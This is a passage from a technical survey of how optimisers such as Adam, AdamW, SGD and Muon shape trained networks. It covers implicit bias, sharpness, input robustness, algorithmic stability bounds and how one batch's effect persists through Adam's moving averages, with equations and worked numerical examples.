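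The solution depends on the dataset. When each of four examples had one large feature of its own and three small ones, one-at-a-time Adam still reached the maximum-norm solution. On ten random points with 50 features each, it reached neither solution. Baek and colleagues explain these results with a simplified version of Adam for $\beta_2$ close to 1. This version also maximises a margin, but with a norm that depends on the training examples. Changing an example can therefore change both the scores and how the margin measures the size of the weights.

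Adam can lose its maximum-norm bias when batches are small, but Signum, an optimiser that moves every weight by the same amount in the direction of that weight's momentum, keeps the bias at any batch size if the momentum coefficient is close enough to 1. Baek and colleagues suggest that losing this bias might help explain why Adam's advantage over SGD shrinks when batches are small, but their proofs cover only linear classifiers.

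AdamW brings the maximum norm back in a different way. Xie and Li showed in 2024 that AdamW implicitly minimises the loss under a limit on the largest weight, as Baek and colleagues summarise the result. The update rule shows where the limit comes from. At each step, weight decay shrinks a weight by $\eta\lambda|\theta|$, while a full-sized Adam step adds at most about $\eta$. The two balance at

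$$|\theta| = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ in PyTorch's convention, the limit is 10. A weight gets close to this limit only if its gradients keep the same sign for a long time. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that starts at zero needs about 10,000 full-sized steps in one direction to reach 63% of the limit.

### Sharp and flat regions

Deep networks have no simple equivalent of the largest-margin direction, so researchers often describe the networks' solutions by their sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly. If the rise is small, the solution lies in a flat region.

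An optimiser can only settle in a region that isn't too sharp for its step size. Take a single weight with loss $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. The gradient is $h\theta$, so each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight by $1-\eta h$. If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, every step overshoots the minimum by more than the last one. If $\hat v$ is roughly constant, Adam's steps are stable when

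$$\frac{h}{\sqrt{\hat v}} < \frac{2(1+\beta_1)}{(1-\beta_1)\,\eta}$$

The right-hand side is $38/\eta$ when $\beta_1$ is 0.9. In a network with many weights, the left-hand side becomes the largest curvature in any direction after Adam's divisors have rescaled the weights. In 2022, Cohen and colleagues studied how this rescaled curvature changes during training.

At a learning rate of 0.001, the largest stable value of $h$ is 380 if $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is 0.01, and 38,000 if $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is 1. Because $\hat v$ is computed from the gradients of earlier batches, the training data help determine how sharp a region Adam can settle in.

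Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, examine a weaker influence that is present even when training is stable. They measure sharpness by moving every weight by at most a small amount $\rho$ and finding the largest rise in loss, which is approximately $\rho$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. They then approximate Adam by an optimiser without memory, whose update has a small additional term. With full batches, this term pushes the weights towards flatter regions if the following coefficient is positive and towards sharper ones if it is negative:

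$$\frac{\beta_1}{1-\beta_1} - \frac{\beta_2}{1-\beta_2}$$

Kingma and Ba's defaults, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, give 9 − 999 = −990. Lowering $\beta_2$ to 0.95, a common choice for language models, gives −10, and setting the two betas equal gives zero.

Noise from small batches adds further terms that can reverse the effect of $\beta_2$. The batch size at which this happens depends on the noise scale, which is the variance of the per-example gradients divided by the squared length of their average. With $\beta_1$ at 0.9, the theory predicts that a higher $\beta_2$ favours flatter regions when the batch is much smaller than twice the noise scale, and sharper regions when it is much larger.

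Cattaneo and Shigida saw this reversal when they trained a small Transformer on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, until it overfitted. A higher $\beta_2$ mostly improved the best result on held-out text with small batches, but worsened it with large ones. The same reversal appeared in the sharpness of a 280-million-parameter language model trained on about 25 billion tokens without repetition. Since the theory drops several terms, they claim only that it predicts the direction of the effect.

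Sharpness is a questionable guide to how a model behaves. In many networks, a developer could multiply all the weights leading into a hidden unit by 10 and divide those leading out by 10 without changing any of the network's outputs, yet the measured sharpness would generally change. Cattaneo and Shigida acknowledge this problem, and they also acknowledge that studies have had mixed results on whether corrected measures of sharpness predict generalisation.

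A flat solution isn't necessarily insensitive to the training data either. In the one-weight example, suppose that removing an example adds a constant 0.1 to the gradient. The minimum moves by 0.001 if the curvature is 100, but by 0.1 if the region is flatter, with a curvature of 1.

### Noise in the input

Altering the inputs of a trained model is another way to compare solutions. In the one-point example, the choice of norm determines which alterations are harmful. Changing the predicted label of the point (3, 0.1) takes an alteration with a Euclidean length of at least 3.00 for the Euclidean classifier, but only 2.19 for the classifier (1, 1). If only the first feature changes, the classifier (1, 1) needs a slightly larger alteration than the Euclidean classifier, 3.10 compared with 3.00.

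*Is Your Neural Network at Risk?* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2024) compared image classifiers trained with SGD, Adam and RMSProp on seven datasets. Accuracy on unaltered test images was similar for all three optimisers. On images altered with random noise or with small changes designed to cause errors, networks trained with SGD had the highest average accuracy for every dataset. Their lead over networks trained with Adam ranged from 3.5 percentage points on SVHN (house numbers) to 16.4 on Caltech101 (photographs of objects).

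The proposed explanation involves spatial frequencies. The low frequencies of an image are gradual changes in brightness, and the high frequencies are fine detail. When Ma and colleagues removed much of the high-frequency content from the training images, the networks still did well on the original test set. The task therefore largely didn't require that content, and ordinary training does little to constrain how a network uses it. Noise in the lowest frequency band affected all the networks similarly, but their responses to noise in higher bands differed noticeably.

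Ma and colleagues also analysed a linear model in which several settings of the weights predict equally well. The harm from the worst input change of a given Euclidean length grows with the Euclidean length of the weights. They prove that, in three dimensions, sign descent, which moves each weight by a fixed amount like a version of Adam without memory, finds a solution more vulnerable to such changes than gradient descent does.

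For real networks, they calculated an upper limit on how much a change in the input can change the output. The limit was lower for SGD on all seven datasets, as the theory suggests, but the gap between the limits was a poor guide to how much more robust SGD was. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the limits for SGD and Adam were nearly the same, at 40.4 and 41.9, although SGD's accuracy on altered images was 10.4 points higher. On SVHN the limits were further apart, at 22.7 and 30.5, but the accuracies were closer. These experiments strongly support the difference in robustness, but its cause is less certain.

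### Comparisons with Muon

Muon, an optimiser that developers now use for some large language models, provides another test of whether an optimiser changes the kind of solution. It keeps momentum but has no second moment, so it doesn't scale each parameter separately. Instead, it treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, whose strengths are called singular values. Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of its momentum matrix to about 1, so weak patterns in the gradient affect the weights about as much as strong ones.

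Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained image classifiers with 11 and 22 million parameters and language models with 124 and 354 million. They used the same tuning procedure and training budget for every optimiser. The networks trained with Muon did better on corrupted inputs and adapted better to new tasks than those trained with Adam or, for images, SGD. With equal budgets, however, a faster optimiser may produce a better model overall, which could explain part of the advantage.

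Stupariu and Manolache (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, make it possible to check this for networks that classify three-dimensional shapes. After a grid search over the learning rate and weight decay, they trained four seeds for each optimiser:

| Network | Adam, clean | Muon, clean | Adam, corrupted | Muon, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGNN | 76.9% | 82.1% | 65.8% | 70.1% |
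| PointNet | 84.5% | 87.2% | 72.9% | 75.9% |
| DGCNN | 87.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 77.8% |

Muon was more accurate throughout, but corruption reduced accuracy by 11 to 12 points with either optimiser. Muon's advantage on corrupted shapes therefore mostly reflects its higher accuracy on clean ones.

The same networks are also evidence against using sharpness to predict generalisation. The PointNet model trained with Muon was more accurate than the one trained with Adam, although its highest curvature was about 22 times as large.

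Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found a case in which Muon's even treatment of patterns is harmful. They added a pixel to images of handwritten digits, and the pixel's position revealed the correct digit. A network could then learn to recognise the digit's shape, the pixel's position, or both. Networks trained with SGD relied mainly on the shape for longer during training, while those trained with Muon relied more on the pixel by the end. On test images without the pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon if the training pixel had been faint, but Muon did better if it had been bright.

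Dragutinović and colleagues explain this by the order in which the networks learn patterns. A network trained with SGD learns the strongest pattern first, which helps if that is the pattern the developer wants, while a network trained with Muon learns all patterns at about the same rate.

The optimiser may therefore influence which changes to the training data matter. Removing the pixel from the training images would presumably change a network that relies on the pixel more than one that relies on the shape.

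### Do the differences survive tuning and scale?

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should choose and design optimisers partly for the solutions they produce. A deep network's loss has many minima, and the optimiser's path determines which of them training can reach, whereas if a loss has a single minimum, a better optimiser only reaches it sooner. In their view, a description of what a network can learn must include the optimiser as well as the architecture and the data.

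One experiment illustrates this by training a small network on three versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another, each with the pixels rearranged differently. It compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimiser that also takes account of how weights affect one another's gradients. Each optimiser was tuned separately and started from the same initial weights. The network trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions and represented the images in fewer dimensions.

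Pascanu and colleagues describe such examples as closer to thought experiments than to a method. They accept the objection that a developer could achieve the same effects by rewriting the network's parameters instead of changing the optimiser, but reply that changing the optimiser may be easier, especially when fine-tuning a large model whose architecture is already fixed.

A more serious doubt is that an optimiser's implicit bias may not matter for a large, well-tuned model. Implicit bias has the most influence when many solutions fit the training data equally well. A language model trained on fresh text never fits it perfectly, so each new batch continues to correct its outputs. With enough data, two optimisers could produce models with different weights but nearly the same predictions.

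Tuning can weaken the differences further, because many of them depend on settings that developers already adjust. A large $\epsilon$ makes Adam behave like momentum SGD, and a small batch can remove Adam's maximum-norm bias. Muon's advantage isn't universal either. Stupariu and Manolache found that, after tuning, Muon was no better than Adam on average on one molecular dataset, Peptides-func, and was worse on another, ZINC.

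Ruan and colleagues' language models are evidence that some differences remain after both tuning and long training, since the models were trained on at least twice as much text as a common rule gives for their size. But the largest has 354 million parameters, far fewer than current commercial models. A more direct test would train much larger models with different optimisers until they reach the same loss and then compare their outputs on altered and unfamiliar inputs.

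## What can be proved about the effect of replacing one training example?

With a single training point, whether the Euclidean or the maximum-norm classifier turned further depended on how the point moved. Cases like this can't establish how sensitive an optimiser is in general, so theorists look for bounds that hold for every dataset. They usually use algorithmic stability, which bounds how much replacing one training example can change a learning algorithm's result.

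For SGD, these bounds can be informative if the loss is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Linear classifiers usually have convex losses, but deep networks don't. For Adam, the published bounds are so large at ordinary settings that they rule out almost nothing.

### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced the strictest common version, uniform stability, in 2002. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, adapted it to algorithms that make random choices, such as SGD. Let $S$ and $S'$ be two training sets of $n$ examples that differ in only one of them, and let $\theta_S$ and $\theta_{S'}$ be the weights that training produces. The algorithm is uniformly stable with coefficient $\tau$ if, for every such pair of training sets and every possible example $z$,

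$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\theta_S; z) - \ell(\theta_{S'}; z)\right] \le \tau$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on $z$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the algorithm's random choices.

The same $\tau$ bounds the expected generalisation gap. Suppose a model has trained on an example $z_i$. Replace $z_i$ with a fresh example from the same source and retrain. Stability implies that the expected loss on $z_i$ rises by at most $\tau$. But the retrained model has never seen $z_i$, so its expected loss on $z_i$ is simply the expected loss on new data. Averaging over all the training examples gives

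$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{test loss}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{training loss}]\,\right| \le \tau$$

This bounds the average gap over training sets and runs, so a single run can have a larger gap. A small gap also isn't enough for a good model, because an optimiser that never moves the weights has a $\tau$ of zero but learns nothing.

### Two runs of SGD

To bound $\tau$ for SGD, Hardt and colleagues imagine training on $S$ and $S'$ side by side. Both runs start from the same weights and, at each step, draw the example at the same position in their lists. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance between the two sets of weights after $t$ steps. The proof assumes that the length of each example's gradient never exceeds $G$ and that the curvature of the loss never exceeds $h$.

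With probability $1 - 1/n$, both runs draw the same example. If their weights already differ, their gradients differ too. For a single weight with loss $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$, each run multiplies its weight by $1-\eta h$, so the distance between the runs does not grow if $\eta \le 2/h$. The same holds for any convex loss with curvature up to $h$.

With probability $1/n$, the runs draw the two examples that differ. Each run then moves by at most $\eta G$, so the distance grows by at most $2\eta G$. Together, the two cases give

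$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_{t+1}] \le \mathbb{E}[\delta_t] + \frac{2\eta_t G}{n}$$

The loss on any example changes by at most $G$ times the distance between the weights, so adding up $T$ steps gives

$$\tau \le \frac{2G^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t$$

Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, $G = 1$ and the learning rate is a constant 0.01. Ten passes over the data, one example at a time, take 500,000 steps, and the learning rates add up to 5,000. The bound is then 0.2, which is informative if the loss can be as high as 1. If $G$ is 10, the bound is 20, which is too large to be informative for such a loss.

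With a constant learning rate $\eta$, the training set size $n$ cancels out, and $K$ passes give a bound of $2G^2\eta K$. Collecting more data therefore tightens the bound only if the developer also lowers the learning rate or makes fewer passes.

The bound improves if the loss is strongly convex, meaning its curvature is at least some positive $\gamma$ in every direction. An L2 penalty is one way to ensure this. A step on a shared example then brings the two runs closer, which offsets the growth from the differing example. The bound becomes $2G^2/(\gamma n)$, however long training continues. With $\gamma = 0.01$ and the other numbers as before, it is 0.004.

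### Deep networks

In a deep network, the loss can curve downwards, so a step on a shared example can push the runs apart. The distance between them may grow by a factor of up to $1+\eta h$ per step. With $h = 10$ and $\eta = 0.01$, this factor is 1.1, which compounds to nearly 14,000 over 100 steps.

Hardt and colleagues get around this by using the time before the runs first differ. Until SGD draws the differing example, the two runs are identical. With 50,000 shuffled examples, there is a 90% chance that this takes more than 5,000 steps. If the learning rate is at most $c/t$ at step $t$, the steps are already small by then. For a loss between 0 and 1, the result is

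$$\tau \le \frac{1+\frac{1}{hc}}{n-1}\,\left(2cG^2\right)^{\frac{1}{hc+1}}\, T^{\frac{hc}{hc+1}}$$

With $c = 0.1$, $h = 10$, $G = 1$ and 500,000 steps on 50,000 examples, the bound is about 0.013. But the learning rates over all those steps add up to only 1.4, the same total as 137 steps at a constant rate of 0.01. Raising $c$ to 1 allows ten times as much movement, and the bound rises to about 3.6, well above the largest possible loss. The theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee only when the learning rates add up to a small total.

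The bound helps explain some common training practices. Weight decay reduces the factor by which the runs separate, and gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a chosen length, reduces $G$. Training for fewer steps also makes the bound smaller, which explains the paper's title.

### Adding momentum

With momentum, a gradient from the differing example continues to affect later steps, even at steps where both runs draw the same example. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, bound the effect of replacing one example for smooth convex losses and any momentum coefficient $\mu$ below 1. They use a weaker definition of stability, on-average model stability, which averages the squared distance between the two runs' weights over random training sets and over the choice of replaced example. A few very sensitive datasets therefore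 can't dominate the result.

For the classic form of momentum, the average squared distance after $t$ steps is at most

$$\left(\frac{2(1+\mu)^2}{(1-\mu)^3} + \frac{t}{(1-\mu)^2\, n}\right)\frac{8e\,h\,\eta^2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{t} \mathbb{E}[L_k]$$

where $L_k$ is the mean training loss at step $k$ and $e$ is about 2.718. The training losses take the place of $G$, so the proof doesn't need a limit on the gradients, and the bound is smaller for a model that fits its data quickly.

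At a fixed learning rate, momentum increases the bound on the distance itself by a factor of the order of $1/(1-\mu)^{3/2}$, which is about 32 when $\mu$ is 0.9. Momentum of 0.9 also makes the steps up to ten times as long. If plain SGD gets a learning rate ten times higher to compensate, the brackets become $72 + t/n$ with momentum and $2 + t/n$ without. After 100 passes, the bound on the distance is then only about 30% higher with momentum, if the training losses are the same. Most of the increase at a fixed learning rate therefore comes from the longer steps. The theorem requires small learning rates, below about $0.0025/h$ when $\mu$ is 0.9.

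The answer can depend on whether stability is defined by the worst replacement or by the average one. Nesterov's method is a version of momentum that computes the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current weights. For quadratic losses and full batches, Chen and colleagues proved that its uniform-stability bound, which covers the worst replacement, grows with the square of the number of steps. They conjectured that the same holds for all convex losses. Attia and Koren refuted the conjecture with a convex problem on which the effect of one example grows at least exponentially with the number of steps. Lei and colleagues proved that, when the method uses randomly chosen examples, the on-average bound grows no faster than a power of the number of steps. These results are compatible because a typical replacement can have a small effect even if the worst one has a very large effect.

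### Adding the second moment

Adam creates another difficulty, because two runs with identical weights can draw the same example and still move apart if their second moments differ. *On the Algorithmic Stability and Generalization of Adaptive Optimization Methods* (Nguyen, Reddi and colleagues, 2022) therefore tracks two distances: $\Delta_t$, the expected distance between the weights, and $\Sigma_t$, the expected distance between the second moments.

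They simplify Adam by setting $\beta_1 = 0$, which removes the first moment, and by leaving out the bias correction. The result is closer to RMSProp than to Adam as developers use it. They also assume that the loss has a maximum, that gradients are no longer than $G$, that curvature is at most $h$, and that $v$ stays between a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. If $r$ is the lower limit plus $\epsilon$, which they put inside the square root, the two distances obey

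$$\Delta_{t+1} \le (1+\eta_t U)\,\Delta_t + \eta_t V\,\Sigma_t + \frac{2\eta_t G}{n\sqrt r}$$

$$\Sigma_{t+1} \le \beta_2\,\Sigma_t + (1-\beta_2)\left(2hG\,\Delta_t + \frac{2G^2}{n}\right)$$

$$U = \frac{h}{\sqrt r}\left(1+\frac{(1-\beta_2)G^2}{r}\right), \qquad V = \frac{\beta_2 G}{2r^{3/2}}$$

Once the weights differ between the two training runs, the gradients differ too, which makes the second moments differ. The different second moments then produce different step sizes, which move the weights further apart.

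For a learning rate of $c/t$ and a fixed $\beta_2$, Nguyen and colleagues derive a bound that contains the factor $e^{(1-\beta_2)DT}$, where $D$ depends on $h$ and $G$ and is always at least 1.5. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, this factor is at least 3.3 million after 10,000 steps and ten trillion after 20,000. They call the bound loose but still conclude from it that Adam is more stable when $\beta_2$ is closer to 1.

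The two inequalities don't support that conclusion very well. The second one makes the new $\Sigma$ at most a weighted average of the old $\Sigma$ and the expression in brackets. A weighted average can't be larger than its largest part, so $\Sigma$ never exceeds $2hG$ times the largest $\Delta$ so far, plus $2G^2/n$. Putting this into the first inequality gives a growth rate for $\Delta$ of

$$U + 2hG\,V = \frac{h}{\sqrt r}\left(1+\frac{G^2}{r}\right)$$

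per unit of learning rate, and $\beta_2$ has cancelled out. With a learning rate of $c/t$, the bound on $\Delta$ then grows as a power of $T$. The exponential factor, and most of the advantage of a high $\beta_2$, came from a cruder way of solving the same inequalities.

The stronger evidence for a high $\beta_2$ is experimental. Nguyen and colleagues trained small networks on 31 artificial examples, then replaced one example and retrained from the same initial weights, with 20 trials per setting. Higher values of $\beta_2$ gave a smaller distance between the two sets of trained weights and a smaller generalisation gap. They found the same pattern with a larger network, VGG11, on CIFAR-10. All these runs used $\beta_1 = 0$, so the results may not carry over to Adam with its usual momentum.

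The growth rate also shows how much the second moment enlarges the bound. The factor $h/\sqrt r$ is the growth rate SGD would have if its learning rate were divided by $\sqrt r$. The other factor, $1 + G^2/r$, comes from the second moments moving apart. If $G$ is 1 and $v$ never falls below 0.01, this factor is about 101. If some parameters have almost no gradient, $r$ is close to $\epsilon$ and the factor is about a hundred million.

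For AdamW, Nguyen and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't grow with the number of steps, provided that weight decay is strong enough. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, their condition requires weight decay to remove more than 95% of every weight at each step, whereas the typical settings mentioned earlier remove 0.01%.

### A bound that depends on the loss function

Lashkari and Gheibi (2023), in *Lipschitzness Effect of a Loss Function on Generalization Performance*, keep both of Adam's moments. Their result uses the Lipschitz constant $\kappa$ of the loss function, which is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the network's output. After $K$ passes over the data, their bound for Adam is

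$$\tau \le \frac{2\eta\kappa^2 K}{\epsilon}$$

This is the convex bound for SGD divided by $\epsilon$, with $\kappa$ in place of $G$. One of the paper's experiments used a learning rate of 0.00002 and 15 passes over the training data. With these values and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the bound is $60{,}000\,\kappa^2$.

The proof divides by $\epsilon$ because it allows a large gradient and a second moment of zero at the same time. This can't happen in Adam, since $v$ includes the current gradient. In a network with a hundred million weights, a step that moves every weight by the learning rate has a length of $10{,}000\,\eta$, whereas the proof allows a length of $100{,}000{,}000\,\eta\kappa$.

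The proof also fails to establish that Adam's step doesn't push the runs apart on a batch that both share. Lashkari and Gheibi argue that $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ is approximately 1 or −1 and therefore approximately equal in both runs. But the ratio can be much closer to 0, as it was for the parameter with alternating gradients, and it can have opposite signs in the two runs. The result is better read as a heuristic argument for choosing a loss with a small Lipschitz constant.

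The experiment testing this idea used networks that estimate people's ages from photographs. The loss with the smaller constant gave a smaller generalisation gap after the first five or six epochs. However, its learning rate was five times that of the other loss, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the constant.

For AdamW, their bound increases with weight decay, whereas Nguyen and colleagues attribute improved stability to weight decay. Both results can be correct because they are upper bounds, which depend on how a proof treats each term as well as on what the optimiser does.

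### Is Adam less stable than SGD?

Even with an upper bound of 60,000 for Adam and 0.2 for SGD, Adam's result may change less than SGD's. Showing that an algorithm is unstable requires a problem on which its result actually changes a lot.

In Wilson and colleagues' classification problem, full-batch Adam gives a negative example a total of −1 if it has trained on it and 0.25 if it hasn't. Replacing that example with another negative one therefore raises the squared error on the original from 0 to about 1.56. Adam's weights are 0.25 or −0.25 regardless of the number of training examples, so the error would rise by just as much with a million examples. With SGD, the error rises to only 0.004 with 100 examples, and to less with more.

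Because the squared error is convex, no general bound for full-batch Adam with $\epsilon = 0$ can shrink towards zero as the training set grows, even if the bound covers only convex losses. This helps to explain why the proofs for Adam rely on $\epsilon$ or on a lower limit for $v$. Only one example contributes to the gradient of a private feature, and that gradient is averaged over the whole training set. As the set grows, the gradient and its $v$ approach zero, but Adam without $\epsilon$ still takes a full-sized step.

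This settles the comparison only for one problem, with full batches. In the move from (3, 0.1) to (0.1, 3), the maximum-norm solution was the more stable one, and Tang and colleagues' results show that Adam can behave very differently with small batches. Experiments are needed to determine whether Adam is less stable on the networks and data that developers use.

Even a tight bound on $\tau$ would leave much about the model unknown. A small change in the weights implies a small change in the loss, but the reverse doesn't hold. An answer that was close to a tie can also flip with hardly any change in the loss.

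The definition averages over random choices, which can hide larger changes. Suppose a model trained on $S$ gets a question right with half of all seeds, and a model trained on $S'$ gets it right with only the other half. The expected losses can be equal, in which case this question adds nothing to $\tau$, even though replacing one example changes whether the answer is right for every seed.

### When training never settles

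SGD with a constant learning rate often keeps moving through the weights long after the loss has levelled off. The general convex bound grows with every step, so for an endless run it is infinite. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, propose to compare average losses over time instead of final weights. For each example $z$, they define

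$$\langle \ell_z\rangle_S = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell(\theta_t; z)$$

An algorithm is statistically stable with coefficient $\tau$ if replacing one training example changes this average by at most $\tau$ for every $z$. The runs with and without the replacement may still end up in entirely different regions of weight space. If training settles on one point, the definition reduces to ordinary algorithmic stability.

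The definition assumes that the average exists and is the same for almost all initial weights. As evidence, Chandramoorthy and colleagues trained four VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 from different starts. The weights followed clearly different paths, but the networks' test accuracies, averaged over time, approached similar values. They acknowledge that with a small learning rate, different starts may lead to different averages.

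Statistical stability also bounds the gap between the time-averaged training and test losses. For 50,000 examples and a maximum loss of 1, the average test loss exceeds the average training loss by at most about $608\tau + 0.012$, with 95% confidence. This bound is 0.07 when $\tau$ is 0.0001 and 0.62 when $\tau$ is 0.001, so it is useful only if the average losses are very stable.

A second theorem relates $\tau$ to how quickly the loss forgets its starting point. Replacing one example changes the behaviour of the loss slightly at each step, by an amount of the order of $1/n$. If a share $q$ of any disturbance survives each step, the disturbances add up to the order of

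$$\frac{1}{n(1-q)}$$

The bound is ten times as high for a loss that retains 99% of a disturbance at each step as for one that retains 90%. The retained disturbances add up to a finite total, so the bound stays finite however long training runs.

Chandramoorthy and colleagues couldn't measure $q$ directly, so they instead used the autocorrelation of the test loss, which is how closely the loss at one time is related to the loss later. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with up to half of the labels corrupted. Corruption levels with higher autocorrelation also had larger generalisation gaps. At the highest level, where the network could no longer fit its training data well, both the gap and the autocorrelation shrank. They present this measure as a rough heuristic.

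The definition involves only losses, so it could also apply to Adam, but these experiments all used SGD with momentum and a constant learning rate. Developers often lower the learning rate towards zero at the end of training, which makes the weights settle. They then release the weights from a single training step. A model whose average loss over time is stable can still give different answers from one step to the next.

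## How does one batch keep acting through Adam's memory?

A stability bound limits how far apart two training runs can end up, but it doesn't describe how their difference develops from step to step. Suppose two runs differ only in the batch they receive at one step. Immediately after that step, the runs differ only in their weights under plain SGD, but under Adam they also differ in the two moments, which affects the updates on later batches.

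### A small difference under SGD

While the two sets of weights are close, their gradients on a shared batch differ by about $H\delta$. Here $\delta$ is the difference between the weights, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that gives the curvature of the loss in every direction. One step of SGD changes the difference to

$$\delta_{t+1} = (I - \eta H)\,\delta_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. With a single weight and a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 1 multiplies the difference by 0.9 at each step, so after 20 steps it has shrunk to 0.12 of its original size. A curvature of −1 multiplies it by 1.1 at each step, and after 20 steps it is 6.7 times as large.

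*Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) applies the same factor to the random noise in gradients. It estimates that if the curvature $h$ is positive, a fluctuation lasts for about $1/(\eta h)$ steps, which is 10 steps in the first example. A deep network has directions of positive and negative curvature, and its curvature changes with every batch, so part of a difference can fade while another part grows.

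### Adding the two moments

Under Adam, each weight has three differences to follow: $\delta\theta$ in the weight itself, $\delta m$ in the first moment and $\delta v$ in the second. Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, derived how a step on a shared batch changes all three. For one weight with curvature $h$ and gradient $g$, the moments change as follows:

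$$\delta m' = \beta_1\,\delta m + (1-\beta_1)\,h\,\delta\theta$$

$$\delta v' = \beta_2\,\delta v + 2(1-\beta_2)\,g\,h\,\delta\theta$$

In each line, the first term is what remains of the old difference. The second term is there because different weights produce different gradients, even on the same batch. Once the bias correction has faded, the weight then changes by

$$\delta\theta' = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\delta\theta + M\,\delta m' + V\,\delta v'$$

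$$M = -\frac{\eta}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}, \qquad V = \frac{\eta\, m}{2\sqrt v\,(\sqrt v+\epsilon)^2}$$

where $M$ and $V$ measure how much a small change in each moment alters the step. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives a single linear map:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\delta\theta'\\ \delta m'\\ \delta v'\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} a & \beta_1 M & \beta_2 V\\ (1-\beta_1)h & \beta_1 & 0\\ 2(1-\beta_2)gh & 0 & \beta_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\delta\theta\\ \delta m\\ \delta v\end{pmatrix}$$

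$$a = 1-\eta\lambda + \big[(1-\beta_1)M + 2(1-\beta_2)gV\big]h$$

In a network with many weights, $h$ becomes the Hessian, so a difference in one weight can spread to others. Multiplying the maps of successive steps gives the effect after any number of steps. The product depends on the order of the batches. Researchers also use it to score training examples.

Replacing one batch with another changes both of Adam's moving averages, $m$ of the gradient and $v$ of the squared gradient. If the gradient changes from $g$ to $g+\xi$, $m$ immediately changes by $(1-\beta_1)\xi$ and $v$ by $(1-\beta_2)(2g\xi+\xi^2)$. The change in $m$ keeps pushing the weight in the direction of the new batch's step, while the change in $v$ alters the length of later steps. Raising $v$ by 1% shortens a step by about 0.5%, which has no effect on a weight that isn't moving.

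The first path delays the effect considerably. Suppose $v$ stays fixed, there is no weight decay, $\beta_1$ is 0.9 and $\eta h/\sqrt v$ is 0.1. The difference in the weight then grows until step 12, when it is 5.5 times as large as after the first step. It then shrinks and changes sign around step 36. Under SGD with $\eta h = 0.1$, the difference would be largest after the first step and shrink by a tenth at each later step. An experimenter who checked the difference only after Adam's first step would therefore greatly underestimate the effect, and checking only at step 40 would give the wrong direction.

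### One very large gradient

The linear map holds only for small differences. For a batch with an unusually large gradient, the $\xi^2$ term dominates the change in $v$, so this case needs a separate calculation.

Suppose that late in training, one batch gives a parameter a very large gradient $G$. The part of the step that comes from this gradient has the size

$$\eta\,\frac{(1-\beta_1)\,|G|}{\sqrt{\beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)G^2}} \;<\; \eta\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}$$

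where $v$ is the second moment before the batch arrives. However large $G$ is, its own contribution on the step it enters stays below 3.16 learning rates with betas of 0.9 and 0.999, and below 0.45 with 0.9 and 0.95. Kingma and Ba reached the same expression for a parameter whose earlier gradients were all zero.

The price of this limit is that $G^2$ stays in $v$ and shrinks the steps that later batches cause. The table gives the effects of a gradient 100 times the usual size, assuming that the squared gradients before and after it stay at their usual level:

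| | $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | $\beta_2 = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier's own contribution on its first step, in learning rates | 3.0 | 0.45 |
| Its total contribution through $m$, in learning rates | 30 | 5.8 |
| Divisor just afterwards, compared with normal | 3.3 times | 22 times |
| Steps until the divisor is within 5% of normal | 4,600 | 166 |

If this parameter's ordinary gradients were all equal, it would normally move by one learning rate per step. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the larger divisor would reduce its total movement by about 1,500 learning rates, or about 50 times as much as the outlier contributes through $m$. At $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the reduction would be about 96 learning rates. Real gradients partly cancel, which makes the reduction smaller. Adam therefore limits the immediate effect of a large gradient but prolongs its later effect, and a lower $\beta_2$ shortens that later effect.

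Most of the outlier's own contribution comes after its first step, even if later batches give the parameter no gradient. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) proves, for a simplified version of Adam, that the expected total movement between two rare gradients stays below a limit set by the betas.

Several large gradients in a row can produce a longer step than a single one. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) derives a general limit on the step of $\sqrt{(1-\beta_1)/(1-\beta_2)}$ learning rates. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, this is 10 learning rates for $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and 1.41 for $\beta_2 = 0.95$. The longest possible step with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ is actually about 7.3 learning rates, and reaching it requires a long series of gradients with the same sign, each 11% larger than the one before.

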